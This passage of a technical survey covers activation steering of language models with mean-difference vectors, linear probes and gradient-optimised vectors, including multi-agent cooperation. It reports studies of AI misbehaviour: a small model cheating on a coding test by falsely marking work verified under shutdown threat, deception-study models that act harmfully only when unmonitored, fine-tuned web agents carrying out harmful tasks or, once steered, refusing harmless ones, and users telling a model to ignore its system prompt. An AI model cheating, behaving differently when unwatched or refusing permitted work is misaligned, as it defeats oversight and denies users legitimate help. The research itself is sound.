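These predictors come from a single model answering two-choice questions, and neither Sun and Zhang nor Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report them for their vectors. A cooperation vector could also score well on both and still fail. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prompts, a linear probe separated the two kinds of history perfectly at every layer, and vectors from separate samples were almost identical, yet clamping along those vectors hardly made the model cooperate. Both of Braun's measures depend on the examples the experimenter chose to contrast, so a high score is informative only if those examples differ in the model's own decision.

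## Steering with linear probes

A linear probe detects a concept in a model's activations, and researchers often reuse its weight vector for steering. For example, they could train a probe to separate the activations that precede cooperation from those that precede defection, then steer along its weight vector. Labelling the activations by the model's own decision would avoid the problem with Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prompts, but the direction that best detects a behaviour may still be a poor direction for changing it.

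### From classifier to steering vector

For a cooperation probe, a researcher would store activations from just before the model names its move and label each one y = 1 if the model then cooperates and y = 0 if it defects. The probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, w is the weight vector and b is a constant. The output p is the estimated probability that the label is 1. Training changes w step by step to make the correct labels more probable, and each step moves w in the direction

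Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

summed over the stored activations. Each activation counts in proportion to the probe's error on it. Suppose the two classes are equally large and training starts with w and b at zero. Every pᵢ is then 0.5, so cooperative activations have a weight of 0.5 and uncooperative ones a weight of −0.5, and the first step moves w exactly along the mean-difference vector. As training continues, examples that the probe already classifies confidently lose influence, and w turns away from that starting direction. Researchers often add a penalty on the size of w to prevent overfitting, and a strong penalty keeps w close to the mean difference. Two probes trained on the same data with different penalties can therefore give different steering vectors.

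To steer with the probe, the researcher scales w to length one and adds αw to the activation, as with any other steering vector. Steering does not use the constant b.

Some methods follow the probe's gradient at run time instead of adding w, but for a linear probe this changes little. The slope of the sigmoid at any point is p(1 − p), so by the chain rule the gradient of the probe's output with respect to the activation is

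∇ₕp = p(1 − p)w

Since p(1 − p) is a positive number, the gradient always points along w. The same is true of the gradient of log p, which is (1 − p)w. If an algorithm climbs log p in steps of size η, each step adds η(1 − p)w to the activation, and after several steps the total is

h′ = h + αw, with α = η Σ(1 − pₜ)

where pₜ is the probe's output before step t. Gradient ascent on a linear probe and adding w therefore produce the same direction and differ only in how far they move. With η = 1, a step from p = 0.1 adds 0.9w, and a step from p = 0.9 adds only 0.1w. Gradient ascent thus pushes hardest on the activations that score lowest, and an operator could get the same effect without gradients by setting the strength from the probe's score.

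### Why the best detector can be a weak lever

A good detector gives little weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary widely, because a difference there is poor evidence of the label. Let Δμ be the mean-difference vector and Σ_W the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much the activation's entries vary, separately and together, among examples of one class. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best linear detector is

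w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

and logistic regression converges on this direction as the number of examples grows.

Suppose activations have only two entries, h₁ and h₂, and the mean difference is (1, 1). Within each class, the entries vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Multiplying by the inverse covariance then divides each entry of the mean difference by its variance, which gives w = (0.25, 4). The probe puts sixteen times as much weight on h₂, the less noisy entry, although the class means differ equally in both.

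The standard measure of a detector's quality is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Along w, the class means are 4.25 apart and the standard deviation is 2.06, which gives a separation d′ of 2.06 and an AUROC of 0.93. Along the mean difference, the means are 2 apart with the same standard deviation, so d′ is 0.97 and the AUROC is 0.75.

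Steering depends on where the push moves the activation. Scaled to length one, the probe's push is (0.06, 1.00), almost entirely along h₂, and the mean difference's push is (0.71, 0.71). The cosine similarity between them is 0.75. If only movement along the mean difference changes the model's behaviour, the probe's push has 25% less effect than a mean-difference push of the same length.

Between these two directions lies a continuous family. Adding the same amount λ to every variance before inverting the covariance makes the probe less sensitive to differences in variance:

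w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix. The direction is the best detector when λ is 0 and approaches the mean difference as λ grows. A natural unit for λ is τ, the average within-class variance of an entry, which is 2.125 in this example.

| λ | Direction before scaling | AUROC | Cosine similarity to mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.25, 4) | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| τ | (0.16, 0.42) | 0.86 | 0.91 |
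| Very large | proportional to (1, 1) | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The example assumes that behaviour responds only to movement along the mean difference. If the later layers used only h₂, the probe would be the better steering direction, because a push along it moves h₂ by 1.00, compared with 0.71 for a push along the mean difference. The stored activations don't show which entries the later layers use.

One reason to still favour the mean difference is that, across natural examples, the activation on average moves along it, and not along w, when the probe's score rises. In the example with equal classes, the covariance of all the activations together has 4.25 and 0.5 on its diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. Multiplying it by w gives the direction of this average movement, (2.06, 2.06), which is parallel to the mean difference, (1, 1). A push along w therefore raises the score in a way that the model's own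 activations rarely do. Whether the later layers respond to such a push needs to be tested.

### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

Sadeghi and Becker tested this family of directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer slightly below the middle of each. They used 817 questions with 5,882 true and false answers for truthfulness, and 2,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses for sentiment. They computed the directions from half of the data and tested them on the other half. They judged truthfulness steering by whether it raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the strongest false one, and sentiment steering by whether it made positive words more likely than negative ones after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

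All the directions were compared at the same level of side effects on neutral text, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and concept. This is a small change, comparable to shifting a choice between two words from 50–50 to about 53–47.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, where the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest with λ between 10 and 316 times τ, much closer to the mean difference.

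How well probes steered compared with the mean difference depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. In Llama, it raised the log-probability margin between the true answer and its strongest rival by 0.07 nats, which multiplies the true answer's odds against that rival by about 1.07. The mean difference raised the margin by 0.33 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 1.39. For sentiment, the best probe had 99% to 111% of the mean difference's effect, and a direction between the two did better than either. When Sadeghi and Becker chose that direction on one part of the test data and measured it on another, it beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%.

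The sentiment result depended largely on the texts used. The probe had been fitted to the first 120 words of each review, but steering began after the first 24 words and the added phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matching texts for fitting and steering. The table gives the effect of steering at λ = τ as a percentage of the effect of steering with the mean difference. It also gives the prediction for the original texts from a model in which only movement along the mean difference matters.

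| Concept | Model | Predicted | Measured, original texts | Measured, matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 38% | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 33% | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 33% | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 59% | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 63% | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 57% | 100% | 54% |

With matching texts, this direction was much weaker than the mean difference in five of the six cases. The best sentiment probes had also moved towards the mean difference, as far as 32τ in Llama, so the last column understates the best probe's potential effect there. The 130% for truthfulness in Gemma is mostly due to a weaker mean difference. Matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the prompt, which cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19 nats.

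The predictions use the same reasoning as the two-entry example, with one correction for the fixed budget. The cosine similarity between the direction at τ and the mean difference was between 0.25 and 0.46, far lower than in the example. Because this direction disturbed neutral text less, the budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, but this only partly offset the lower similarity. Across the whole family, the correlations between predicted and measured effects were at least 0.91. But the predictions were too low for Gemma and for sentiment with the original texts, so movement along the mean difference cannot fully explain the effects.

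Sadeghi and Becker then checked ten layers in each model. For each layer and concept, they found the range of directions that detected the concept to within one standard error of the best one, and the corresponding range for steering. The steering range lay further towards the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, and the two ranges did not overlap in 55 of those 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer. The ranges were narrow because the standard errors were small. At layer 14 of Llama, for example, the best truthfulness probe beat its nearest competitor by 0.0065 in AUROC, with a standard error of 0.0023. However, the 60 combinations are not independent tests, because they share three models and two datasets.

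A concept can also be easy to detect at a layer where steering does almost nothing. At layer 28 of Llama, the best truthfulness probe still had an AUROC of 0.937, but adding the mean difference raised the margin by only 0.011 nats, compared with 0.455 at layer 10. The side-effect budget was larger at layer 28 than at most other layers, so a weaker push probably does not explain the small effect.

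Truthfulness and sentiment are different from cooperation, and a change in log-probability may not change the model's answer. Sadeghi and Becker also calculated their directions from a formula instead of training probes. When there are fewer examples than entries in the activation, a logistic probe with almost no regularisation penalty tends towards a different direction, the one that leaves the widest gap between the nearest examples of the two classes. However, Sadeghi and Becker cite earlier studies of trained probes in which the mean difference sometimes steered better than the probes. They advise checking how well a probe steers before reusing it.

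### Carrying a direction to another model

A group of agents may run on different models, and training a new vector for each one takes labelled examples. Sadeghi and Becker tried transferring directions instead. They fitted a linear map between each pair of models from their activations on 12,800 neutral texts, so that

h_B ≈ M h_A + c

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same text. A push δ in model A then becomes Mδ in model B, because the constant c cancels. A probe needs different treatment because it turns an activation into a score. If the reverse map is h_A ≈ N h_B + e, then

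w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·e

so the transferred probe is Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the matrix N with its rows and columns exchanged.

Steering vectors can lose their effect when they are transferred between models using the wrong rule. Gemma's mean-difference vectors had 62% to 81% of the effect of Llama's and Qwen's own vectors when transferred to those models as pushes, but between −13% and 7% when transferred as probes.

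Probes transferred better than steering vectors. Across the three models and two concepts, a transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the target vector's effect, and in 11 of 12 cases this was a smaller share than the probe kept. Part of this gap arises because AUROC changes little near its maximum. When measured by d′ instead, the probes kept 65% to 79% and did better in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than the neutral ones, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

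### Subtracting a probe for cheating

Experiments on agents give weaker evidence but test actions more directly. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post submitted to the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to stop the small model Gemma-2-2B from cheating on a coding test. The prompt told the model that it had failed seven times and would be shut down if it failed an eighth. The model could cheat by setting a variable that falsely marked its solution as verified or, in another scenario, by copying a stored answer.

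The experimenter trained a probe to predict cheating from the model's activations during its responses, then subtracted the probe's direction from every token's activation at layer 20. In two of the three conditions, the experimenter also steered the model with a vector for calm and confidence. Two other language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the model cheated in each response.

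| Condition | Cheating rate according to Sonnet | Cheating rate according to Opus |
|---|---|---|
| False verification, no other vector | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
| False verification, calm and confident vector | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
| Stored answer, calm and confident vector | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |

The average change was 0 percentage points according to Sonnet and −9 according to Opus. Each rate comes from 30 to 50 responses, so each change has a 95% margin of error of about 20 to 25 points. Averaging the three conditions narrows this to roughly 12 to 14 points, which rules out a large, consistent reduction but not a moderate one.

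Other vectors did change the cheating rate. The experimenter built the calm and confident vector from average differences between pairs of stories. Adding it at layer 17 raised false verification from 26% to 44%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 4%. With 50 responses per setting, the 40-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. But in the stored-answer scenario, both adding and subtracting the vector reduced cheating. A vector built from stories about authorised and unauthorised AI agents had a larger effect in one scenario, where the cheating rate was 20% with one sign and 72% with the other. That test used 100 responses per setting, and the 95% confidence interval for the 52-point difference is 40 to 64 points.

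This contrast is suggestive, but the source is weak. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against work written with language models. The judges disagreed widely about the same responses (80% and 33% in the table). The experimenter also used different layers for the probe and the other vectors, and did not match their side effects, so something other than the probe's direction may explain the contrast. The probe may also have detected signs of cheating that appear once the model has started to cheat, and removing those would be too late to prevent it.

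Another set of probes in the post, trained on activations from before the model began to answer, predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the training and test data came from the same 17 conditions. When the experimenter left a whole condition out of training and tested on it, the AUROC fell to about 0.5. The probes had apparently learned to recognise conditions with high cheating rates. A cooperation probe trained on several games could similarly learn to recognise the game, so its accuracy should be measured on games left out of training.

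### Web agents that refuse harmless tasks

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, a study of agents that operate websites, adding a probe's direction had a large effect, but often also affected tasks it was not meant to. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on ordinary web tasks, which made them better at those tasks but also more willing to carry out harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, went from completing 24% of harmful tasks to 62%.

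Hahm and colleagues then trained a probe to distinguish 920 harmful instructions from 920 harmless ones. They took both sets from collections of chat requests because harmful web instructions were scarce. In the fine-tuned Llama agent, the probe's score was positive on average across the tokens of a harmful task but negative at the last token, where the response begins. They added the probe's weight vector to the last token's activation at five layers and reduced the strength by a fifth with each generated token.

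The following results come from their own benchmark, which pairs each harmful task with a similar harmless one, such as buying bananas instead of cocaine.

| Agent | Strength | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 6% | 0% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 16% | 0% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 96% | 98% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | 4% | 0% | 69% |
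| GLM-4-9B | 35 | 94% | 55% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 12% | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95 | 45% | 0% | 63% |

At strength 15, the Llama agent still completed 53% of the harmful tasks. At 20, it refused nearly everything, and none of the six strengths tested made it refuse harmful tasks often without also often refusing harmless ones. The GLM agent was somewhat more selective, but it completed hardly any harmless tasks. Only the Qwen agent became safer without refusing harmless tasks, although it still completed 27% of the harmful ones.

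Hahm and colleagues give no error bars for these results. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 49 tasks. If there were 49 tasks, the 95% margin of error for Qwen's 45% refusal rate would be about 14 points. Qwen's drop in completed harmless tasks, from 76% to 63%, could be due to chance, but the changes in Llama and GLM are much too large to explain that way.

The equation for adding a vector helps to explain the unwanted refusals. After steering, the probe's score is

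w·(h + αw) + b = w·h + b + α‖w‖²

so every activation's score rises by the same amount, α‖w‖². The gap between a harmful task and a harmless one stays exactly as it was, and a push large enough to make the agent refuse the first may carry the second past the same point. The probe contains information about which tasks are harmful, but adding a fixed multiple of w makes no use of it.

Steering also changed the agent's wording, which accounted for part of the effect. Hahm and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't". In one example at strength 20, the agent said it would not search for bananas, then clicked the link for fresh fruit anyway.

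### Using the probe as a gate

Gated steering applies a steering vector only when a probe's score passes a threshold. The vector can come from another method, such as the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on 4,000 factual questions, using steering to try to make three models say "I don't know" instead of giving wrong answers. They trained a probe to predict whether the model could answer correctly, and applied the mean-difference vector only to questions that scored higher than about 90% of those the model had answered correctly.

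Without a gate, steering worked mainly on uncertain errors, meaning wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again. It increased abstention on these by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for a random vector with the same side effects on neutral text. Steering increased abstention on confident errors, which the model repeated in at least four of five further attempts, by only 5, 4 and 2 points. It also changed some correct answers to "I don't know".

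The next table shows the gate's effect. An operator could also protect correct answers by steering every question more weakly, so the last column gives the result of ungated steering at the strength that loses as many correct answers as gated steering does.

| Model | Correct answers lost, ungated | Correct answers lost, gated | Abstention gain, ungated | Abstention gain, gated | Abstention gain, ungated at equal cost |
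|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 63 of 845 | 21 of 845 | 44 points | 29 points | 25 points |
| Qwen | 14 of 472 | 4 of 472 | 30 points | 25 points | 12 points |
| Gemma | 5 of 644 | 4 of 644 | 18 points | 17 points | 15 points |

The gate improved the trade-off most in Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker had decided beforehand that a successful gate should keep at least 80% of the abstention gain and lose at most half as many correct answers as steering without the gate. Only the gate in Qwen met both conditions. In Llama, no threshold they tried met both. In Gemma, steering lost so few correct answers that the result depended on a single question.

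A probe was not always the best gate either. Sadeghi and Becker also tried a simpler signal, the entropy of the model's prediction for the first word of its answer, which is high when the probability is spread over many words. This gate passed in Llama, where it kept 90% of the gain with 46% of the downside, but failed in the other two models.

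## Steering with vectors trained by gradients through the model

To train an optimised vector, a researcher chooses what the steered model should write, then uses gradients through the model to find a vector that makes that text more likely. Mean-difference vectors and probes are computed from stored activations, so the researcher learns how the model responds to them only by testing them. An optimised vector usually does well on whatever its loss measures, but that may be narrower than cooperation. Most of the evidence comes from single models answering questions, and very little comes from games.

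### The training loop

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, train vectors with a method called bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO). Apart from the choice of loss, its loop is typical:

1. Choose a layer and set v to zero.
2. Take a small batch of training examples and run the model on them with v added to the activations at that layer.
3. Compute a loss from the probabilities that the steered model assigns to chosen responses.
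4. Pass the gradient of the loss back through the later layers to v, leaving the weights frozen.
5. Move v a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then return to step 2.

In its simplest form, the update in step 5 is

v ← v − η∇ᵥL

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a toy model's activation consists of two numbers, and the model assigns probability p = 0.40 to "Cooperate" and 0.60 to "Defect". The log-odds of cooperating, log(p/(1 − p)), are −0.41. Suppose the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the activation is g = (2, 1), so a small increase in the first number raises the log-odds twice as much as the same increase in the second.

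If the loss is −log p, the chain rule gives (1 − p)g as the direction that lowers it fastest. Here that is 0.6 × (2, 1) = (1.2, 0.6). With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step moves v from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.3). If the log-odds are linear in v, they rise by 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.5, to about 1.09, and the probability of cooperating rises to about 0.75. The second step is smaller, about (0.25, 0.13), because 1 − p has fallen to 0.25, and it raises the probability to about 0.85.

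In a real model, the log-odds are not linear in v because the later layers respond differently as v grows. The procedure therefore recomputes g at every step, and too large a learning rate can overshoot.

### Promoting, suppressing and preferring responses

The simplest loss promotes a target response y to a prompt x:

L = −log P(y | x; v)

Here P(y | x; v) is the probability that the model, steered with vector v, assigns to the whole response y given prompt x. The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* also describes suppression, which lowers the probability of an unwanted response. One suitable loss is −log(1 − P(y | x; v)), which approaches zero as that probability does.

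If the loss only suppresses "Defect", an agent that stops naming a move would satisfy it just as well as an agent that cooperates. Adding a promotion loss for "Cooperate" solves this problem.

BiPO uses pairs of responses to the same question q, one showing the wanted behaviour (r₊) and one showing its opposite (r₋). Its loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(dβ[log(P(r₊ | q; dv)/P(r₊ | q)) − log(P(r₋ | q; dv)/P(r₋ | q))])

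where σ is the sigmoid function and the probabilities without v come from the unsteered model. The term in square brackets measures how far steering has moved the model towards r₊ and away from r₋. For each batch, the procedure sets d to 1 or −1 at random. It therefore trains v to favour the wanted behaviour when added and the opposite behaviour when subtracted. A mean-difference vector has no such training in reverse, and Sun and Zhang's altruism vector worked poorly when they reversed it.

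The number β controls how far the vector can move the model before a pair has little further effect on training. When v is zero, the bracket is zero and every pair has the same weight in the gradient. A pair's weight falls to half that value when β times the bracket reaches log 3. If β is 1, this happens once steering has tripled the odds of r₊ against r₋, but if β is 0.1, a common setting, the odds must grow by a factor of about 59,000, or 11 nats.

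Even 11 nats may be too little for unusual behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, propose a loss called reference-free preference steering (RePS), which drops the comparison with the unsteered model. Its score for a pair is

Δ = (β₊/|r₊|) log P(r₊ | q; v) − (1/|r₋|) log P(r₋ | q; v)

and the loss is −log σ(Δ). Here |r| is the number of tokens in a response. The weight β₊ is the number of nats by which the unsteered model prefers r₋, or 1 if that is larger, so unlikely targets count for more. RePS also trains for the reverse case, but instead of subtracting v it removes any positive component of the activation along v and rewards the ordinary response. During training, it varies the steering strength at random so that the vector works at more than one setting.

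Wu, Yu and colleagues compared the training losses on the AxBench task in which a model must work a given concept into its answer. A language model judged the answers, and the final score runs from 0 to 2.

| Model and layer | BiPO | Promotion | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
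| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

On two larger Gemma-3 models, RePS's lead over promotion shrank to 0.01 and 0.04. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that BiPO does badly because its loss ties the vector to the unsteered model, which assigns the target responses very low probability. The loss formula supports this. Suppose the unsteered model's log-probability is 50 nats higher for the ordinary answer than for the target. With β at 0.1, the weight on that pair's gradient has already halved when steering has only narrowed the gap to 39 nats.

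BiPO's low scores on AxBench are weak evidence about how it would perform in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the model only has to choose between two moves. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prompts, the unsteered Llama-3-8B gave "Cooperate" a log-probability only 0.43 nats below that of "Defect", so a small shift would make cooperation the more likely choice.

### Penalising changes to neutral text

Neither BiPO nor RePS includes a term for text unrelated to the behaviour. BiPO's β limits drift only through the training pairs. A researcher who wants to protect neutral text can add a penalty:

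L_total = L + λK(v)

K measures the divergence on neutral text that Sadeghi and Becker hold fixed in their comparisons, and λ sets its weight. Their budget affects only the strength of each direction, whereas the penalty also affects the direction itself.

K is never negative and equals zero when v is zero, so its gradient there is zero and the penalty has no effect on the first step. For small v, K is approximately ½vᵀFv, where the matrix F measures how sensitive predictions on neutral text are to steering in each direction. If the log-odds of the wanted response are linear in v, as in the toy example, training converges to a vector proportional to F⁻¹g.

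Suppose F has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so neutral text is four times as sensitive to the first number as to the second. The toy gradient (2, 1) then becomes (0.5, 1). The penalty makes the vector mostly change the second number instead of the first, because each unit of cooperation gained through the second disturbs neutral text less.

### When the mean difference is zero

Gradients can give a steering direction when differences in average activation and probes cannot. Suppose the toy model receives the same Prisoner's Dilemma prompt 100 times and samples its move each time, cooperating 40 times and defecting 60 times. The activation at the end of the prompt is the same in every run because the move is sampled afterwards. The average activation before cooperation minus the average before defection is therefore zero, and a probe trained on these activations can do no better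 than guess, but the gradient of the log-odds is still (2, 1).

*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) demonstrates this with a small neural network that moves a character through a grid. The character can take an upper or a lower route to its goal. The network's activations depend only on the current square, so at the fork they are the same whether the character then goes up or down.

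The unsteered network took the upper route with a probability of 43%. Poupart and colleagues tried to raise this with several methods, giving each one examples of both routes. The probability was 41% with a mean-difference vector, 45% with the non-linear run-time classifier of Oozeer and colleagues, and 82% with a vector built from gradients of the chosen actions. When the aim was the lower route, the gradient vector raised its probability from 57% to 83%, while the mean-difference vector lowered it to 52%. The gradient vector did just as well with only one example of each route.

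Poupart and colleagues averaged over every step of each route, so the mean-difference vector in this test was not exactly zero and reflected the squares the character reached after choosing. The comparison also somewhat favoured the gradient method, because its vector acted at two layers while the others acted at one.

Language models are a less extreme case than this network, because their activations reflect the whole conversation and differ whenever the prompts do. But the usual ways of getting a non-zero difference have drawbacks. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos contrasted different histories of play, so their rebuilt vectors may mostly encode the history. Researchers can also fill in an answer and record the activation there, but the model may not be about to act on that answer.

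Cao and colleagues give an example of this with a question about buried gold, from a set about seeking wealth. The filled-in answer was to keep the gold without telling anyone. Even with the mean-difference vector added, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to recommend honesty.

### From training examples to new cases

Optimised vectors also work on new questions about the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues trained theirs on open-ended questions with paired answers, then had GPT-4 rate the steered model's answers to other questions on a scale from 1 to 4. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average rating for power-seeking was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. For wealth-seeking, the corresponding ratings were 1.46, 1.89 and 1.25.

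The vectors also steered two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, one of which answered questions in Chinese. They therefore did not depend on the exact weights or the language of the training examples, although all three models have the same origin.

In a group of agents, one agent may try to persuade another to ignore its instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested something similar by having users tell the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma-3-12B, a vector trained with RePS to suppress a behaviour scored 0.87 out of 2 under this attack, while the better of two written instructions scored 0.43. The behaviours were simple rules about the form of the answer, and the users were scripted.

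A researcher may have very few examples to train on, particularly if a model behaves well whenever someone is checking. The post on single-example vectors tests this case with one model from Poser, a collection of models that other researchers fine-tuned to study deception. In fictional scenarios, the model chooses a harmful action over a benign one only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring it.

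The researchers trained each vector at layer 10 on a single monitored prompt, where the model behaves well. Adding the best vector switched 93.4% of benign choices to harmful ones. Subtracting it switched 83.4% of harmful choices to benign ones and only 1.1% of benign choices to harmful ones. Poser had tried mean-difference vectors built from monitored prompts and found that both adding and subtracting them made the models choose the harmful action.

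These figures are for the best of several vectors, chosen by its results on the test prompts, so a vector trained on a randomly chosen example would probably do worse. The vectors' effects varied widely with the training example, although the median vector among the longer ones also worked well. Vectors trained on single examples to stop a model refusing requests also varied widely. Testing each vector on a few more examples before using it should catch many of the failures, but the method was supposed to work without these extra examples of the behaviour.

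In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) try to avoid training separately for each behaviour. They train a second language model to read a description of the wanted behaviour and output a steering vector. The training loop is the same as before, except that the gradient passes through the vector into the second model's weights. They used about 16,000 descriptions from AxBench, each with 72 prompts.

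HyperSteer's best version takes both the description and the steered model's activations on the current prompt as input, so the vector changes from prompt to prompt. On descriptions it had not seen in training, it scored 0.61 out of 2 with Gemma-2-2B and 0.93 with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.74 and 1.09 on descriptions it had seen. A simpler version that uses only the description scored 0.37 and 0.63 on unseen ones. The descriptions cover topics such as legal terminology and references to Java interfaces. These are very different from a strategy such as "cooperate until the other player defects", and the scores do not show whether HyperSteer could produce a useful vector for one.

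### Satisfying the loss without changing the trait

A vector for Llama-3-8B contains 4,096 numbers, and the loss depends only on the probabilities of certain responses to certain prompts, so many different vectors can lower it. If every training example has "Cooperate" as its target, a vector could lower the loss by making that word more likely in any context, by favouring whichever action the prompt lists first, or by making the agent value the joint outcome. The loss is the same in all three cases, but only the last makes the agent more cooperative in general.

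The post on single-example vectors contains a clear example of this problem. When an experimenter starts Gemma-2-2B's answer with a false statement, such as the claim that Albert Einstein was best known as a musician, the model usually writes "Just kidding!" and then gives the correct facts. The experimenters trained vectors to suppress these retractions. The vectors removed phrases such as "Just kidding!" from every answer, but the model still switched to the correct facts, now without any warning. A mean-difference vector had the same result, so the problem is not specific to vectors trained through the model.

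Poupart and colleagues steered a chess network that predicts the moves of moderately skilled human players. They built separate vectors for three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), each from 40 puzzles. Used alone, a vector raised the log-probability of the correct move in puzzles of its own kind by 0.40 nats on average. With all three vectors added together, the average gain was 0.80 nats.

Adding the vector for pins also helped with forks, so the three vectors probably share some effect, such as making the model play like a stronger player. This is welcome in chess, but it means a vector trained on examples of one skill may mostly improve another.

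Varying the training examples removes some of the easy ways to lower the loss. If the cooperative action is "Circle" in half the examples and "Square" in the other half, a vector that just promotes one word lowers the loss on half of them and raises it on the rest. Changing the order of the actions similarly penalises a preference for the first one. Some examples should also show an opponent who keeps defecting, with defection as the target response. Otherwise, a vector that makes the agent cooperate unconditionally can fit every example, and other agents can exploit an agent that always cooperates.

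### Learning from the outcomes of play

All these losses need someone to specify the right response. In a game, it is often easier to score how the game turned out. The method of Poupart and colleagues uses such scores directly, by computing

v = average of (G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

over the recorded decisions. Here π(a | o) is the probability of the action a that the agent took after observing o, and G is the total reward from that decision onwards. Subtracting a typical reward b reduces random variation. Actions that led to better results than usual pull v towards themselves, and actions that led to worse results push it away. Poupart and colleagues then set the steering strength so that the agent's action probabilities change by a chosen average divergence. In the grid, they aimed for 0.1 nats and measured 0.097.

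The choice of reward decides whether the vector promotes cooperation. In a single round where the toy model cooperates with probability p, the formula reduces to

v = p(1 − p)(G_C − G_D)g

where G_C and G_D are the rewards after cooperating and defecting. Take an opponent who defects, and the payoffs that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos use. If the reward is the agent's own payoff, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. With p = 0.40 and g = (2, 1), v is (−0.48, −0.24), which steers towards defection. If the reward is the two players' combined payoff, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns 2, and v becomes (1.44, 0.72), which steers towards cooperation.

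But all 5 of those points go to the opponent, so rewarding the combined payoff trains the agent to accept exploitation. Over many rounds, G also includes later results, so it could reward retaliation that leads the opponent to start cooperating. The experimenter would need opponents that respond to retaliation, because the vector is trained only on outcomes in the recorded games. Poupart and colleagues, whose players were also not language models, report that vectors built this way changed how teams played in competitive football and kept their effect against other opponents.

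*Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper by Huh and Mohapatra, applies learning from play to language models. They learn steering representations from records of agents interacting. They require hidden variables to reflect the dynamics between the agents and to stay consistent over time, rather than rewarding particular answers. They aim to separate the factors behind strategic behaviour so that an operator can adjust them individually, without labels for each task.

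Huh and Mohapatra test the method on γ-Bench, which *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) introduced as a set of eight classic games with several players, rounds and actions. Their abstract reports consistent improvements in "social and strategic performance" across several families of open models. It gives no scores and names no models or baselines, so readers cannot tell from it whether the method outperforms a mean-difference vector, a probe or a prompt. The abstract also does not specify whether the training loss includes the steered model's output, as BiPO's does.

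Even a large improvement would be hard to attribute to cooperation. The benchmark includes cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive games, and an agent could raise its score in a competitive game by getting better at beating the others. Reporting every player's payoff in each game would show whether the agents had become more cooperative or better at beating each other.

### Data, computation and tuning

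Optimised vectors need fewer examples than is often supposed, but more computation for each one and more decisions by the researcher.

| Method | Examples in one study | Computation | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 500 activation differences (Robertson and colleagues) | Forward passes only | Layer, strength |
| Linear probe | 1,840 instructions (Hahm and colleagues) | Forward passes, then fitting to stored activations | Layer, strength, regularisation penalty |
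| Optimised vector | 72 pairs (RePS) | Forward and backward passes at every step | Layer, strength, loss, learning rate, batch size, length of training |

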